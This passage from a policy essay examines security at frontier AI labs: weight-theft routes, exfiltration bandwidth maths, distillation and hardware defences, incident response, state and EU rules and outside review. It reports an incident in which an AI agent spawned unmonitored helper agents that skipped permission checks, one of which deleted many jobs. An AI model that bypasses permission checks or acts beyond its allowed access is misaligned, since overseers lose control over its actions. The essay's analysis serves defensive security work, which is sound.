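Written commitments have meanwhile become less binding. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from about 2 to about 4, depending on what a model can do, but doesn't promise to reach them. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if its competitors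 match them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes with approval that the new version recommends that the industry reach level 4 and protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

### Safeguards for the routes leaks have taken

Peter Williams ran the company whose exploits he sold, and he supervised the inquiry into the leak. Requiring two people to approve any access to model weights is the obvious defence against someone like him, and Anthropic lists this among its ten main controls. The first person must not be able to order the second to agree, and whoever investigates a leak should report to someone outside the suspect's part of the company. Most employees never need the weights file itself, and RAND also recommends software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them.

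AI agents now have to count as insiders too. Anthropic's August report describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and the company found out only because of the deletions. It believes the agent deleted the jobs by mistake but has no record to confirm this. An agent that copied a file instead would have been much harder to notice.

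Packaging mistakes need a different defence, which is to list the files allowed in a release instead of the files to leave out. The Claude Code leak happened because a list of files to leave out didn't mention source maps. A list of allowed files would have kept them out, along with any other kind of file nobody had thought to exclude. An automatic check should inspect the finished package, as customers will receive it, and block publication if it contains anything unexpected.

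Partners have been a weak point at several companies. LLaMA and Miqu both leaked through people who had been given the files by their owners. In April 2026, some contractors who worked for Anthropic's data-labelling vendors used a flaw in a platform to obtain an API key, a code that gives access to models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes, and nobody had reached the weights.

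After this intrusion, Anthropic wrote that its earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It could still end the intrusion in an afternoon because the contractors had only an access key, not a copy of the model. Mistral could not do the same when a customer's employee posted its Miqu model online. Partners should therefore use a model through the owner's service whenever possible, and each person should have a separate key that expires early.

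Limits on outgoing data work well for weights because the files are so large. If a model takes up S bytes and the connection carries r bits per second, copying it takes:

T = 8S / r

A two-terabyte model would take about 4.4 hours to copy at one gigabit per second, 18.5 days at ten megabits and six months at one megabit. In six months, an open-weight model might well have caught up. A thief could copy the model faster by compressing it first. At the ratio hobbyists achieved with LLaMA, the 18.5 days would fall to five and a half. A thief could also use several connections at once, so the limit has to apply to the combined traffic of all outbound connections.

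RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them very useful, with almost no side effects, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt normal work. The calculation supports the first group's view for weights, provided the laboratory also bans portable drives, since a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The limits would do little to protect the other items in the ranking. At ten megabits per second, the 59.8-megabyte file that exposed Claude Code would leave in 48 seconds, and a list of unreported flaws would take even less time.

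Laboratories need separate defences against distillation, because the copier uses only answers that the laboratory sends out anyway. Anthropic shows customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. It also has a smaller model paraphrase the passages that Fable 5 writes between its actions. When the company trained other models on the altered answers, they gained clearly less in coding and hacking than models trained on the originals, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them. It also expects that closing off routes such as distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive.

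### Protection in hardware

A laboratory that rents computers controls the software on them but not the building, the cables or the neighbouring machines. Confidential computing is meant to protect the model even from the company that owns the machines. It runs the model inside a protected part of the hardware and encrypts what passes between the chips.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the technique still has serious limits. It adds roughly 10–20% to response times, so most commercial services run without it. A single machine that doesn't support it breaks the protection for the whole group. The weights are also unencrypted in the graphics chip's memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be far too slow, so someone with physical access to the chip might be able to read them.

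The CloakLM software tries to make model weights read from memory useless to a thief. Programs normally store weights in large, orderly blocks, and a thief can work out the model's structure from that order. CloakLM shuffles the weights within and between layers, scatters them across memory, and slows the traffic that an eavesdropper could record. The legitimate program keeps a map of the weights and runs at nearly its normal speed. CloakLM doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the operating system, because that intruder can read the map. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", which seems realistic for software that supplements other defences without replacing any of them.

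More than 20 experts helped choose and rank the tasks that remain for the field in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026 (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. A tamper-proof hardware module to hold the weights ranked eighth, and RAND had called for something similar in 2024. Neither was among the ten most cost-effective tasks. The tasks on that list tended to be plainer, such as response plans, which ranked third, and government background checks for staff in sensitive roles, which ranked tenth.

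The second most cost-effective task was writing specifications for high-level security testing, which the company Irregular sells. Several Irregular employees co-wrote the paper and helped design the survey. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Even without the survey, the history of leaks supports the case for response plans.

### The day after a leak

FireEye published ways to detect its stolen tools on the day it announced the theft, whereas the NSA warned Microsoft months after the first sign of trouble. A laboratory can prepare to respond as quickly as FireEye did. For every flaw it stores, it can keep a finished report and contact details for the person who can fix it. It can also write detection rules in advance, keep a current list of the keys and accounts a thief might take, and practise cancelling them.

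Old records help laboratories find out what happened. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because comparing many requests over time was the only way it caught several attackers who were misusing stolen accounts. Customers with contracts under which the company keeps none of their data may well object, and the stored conversations could also leak.

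A plan for responding to a leak works for exploits, because defenders can patch and monitor the machines that an exploit attacks. It hardly works for stolen model weights, because the thief can run them in private. Cancelling access keys doesn't help either, since the thief no longer needs the owner's service.

A few steps would still be worth taking after a model is stolen. The laboratory could immediately give defenders full access to the model, since withholding it would no longer keep it from attackers. It could report every undisclosed flaw the model had found and ask software makers to fix the worst ones first. Cloud companies and model-sharing sites could look for copies, though previous takedowns suggest that this would only slow the spread. A watermark might identify the person who leaked the file. None of these steps would take the capability back from the thief, so laboratories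 should spend far more on preventing weight theft than on planning for it. For stored flaws, they should divide spending more evenly between prevention and planning.

### Legal duties

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, but the law doesn't prescribe a level of security. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

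California counts the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under this rule, a company that discovered a theft could therefore say nothing until somebody got hurt, when a warning would be much less useful. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law in many respects but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

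Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing, which is roughly RAND's level 3. They must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is free to download. This exemption fits the record of past leaks, since leaking the less capable model would change little.

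All three sets of rules concentrate on models, and none is designed for a laboratory's store of flaws in other companies' software, although a leak from it could hurt people within days. Requiring laboratories to report such flaws promptly to the software's makers, and to warn them immediately after a theft, would fill this gap with little burden.

### The price of high security

Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen acknowledges stronger security could slow the companies down. They would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see. A company that did this alone might lose its lead to a less careful one. RAND judged in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security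 community. A first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has since appeared, but a working data centre that meets it is still a long way off.

This is a good argument against demanding level 5 for everything immediately, but a much weaker one against protecting the top of the ranking. A model on sale needs a connection to millions of customers, but an unreleased one doesn't, so the most valuable weights are also the easiest to isolate. Isolation would mainly inconvenience the company's own researchers, who want to use the new model every day. Better internal software would reduce that inconvenience, and few researchers need direct access to the weights.

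Leading AI companies can evidently delay a launch for a while without immediate disaster. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks in November 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, and not only those against theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay.

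Competition is the harder part of the objection, and only common rules or public money can remove it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories could do much more and the government should require them to. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint towards level 5. Public funding makes sense where the danger goes beyond the company's own losses, as with a model that can break into other people's computers. It makes less sense for measures such as checking a package before publishing it, which any software company should pay for itself.

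### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A company that keeps everything secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders have already found several at Anthropic. An outside tip exposed the contractors' access to Mythos Preview. A researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. But in the August risk report, Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten controls that protect the weights and didn't say which six, so readers can't judge how well those controls work.

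Outsiders need different kinds of access, however. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes governments, which want to assess a model before anyone else sees it, from independent evaluators and from defenders who use models to find flaws. Most of them can work through the laboratory's service. Researchers who need the weights can study them on the laboratory's machines without being able to take a copy away.

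Security reviewers need the withheld details more than they need the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already has rules for choosing external reviewers of its risk reports and for what they can access. A reviewer who can read the unredacted report and publish a verdict gives the public much of the benefit of openness without giving attackers instructions. Anthropic objected that RAND had rated its security without seeing its systems. Giving a reviewer access to those systems, with no veto over the reviewer's conclusions, would answer that objection and show whether the company is at level 3.
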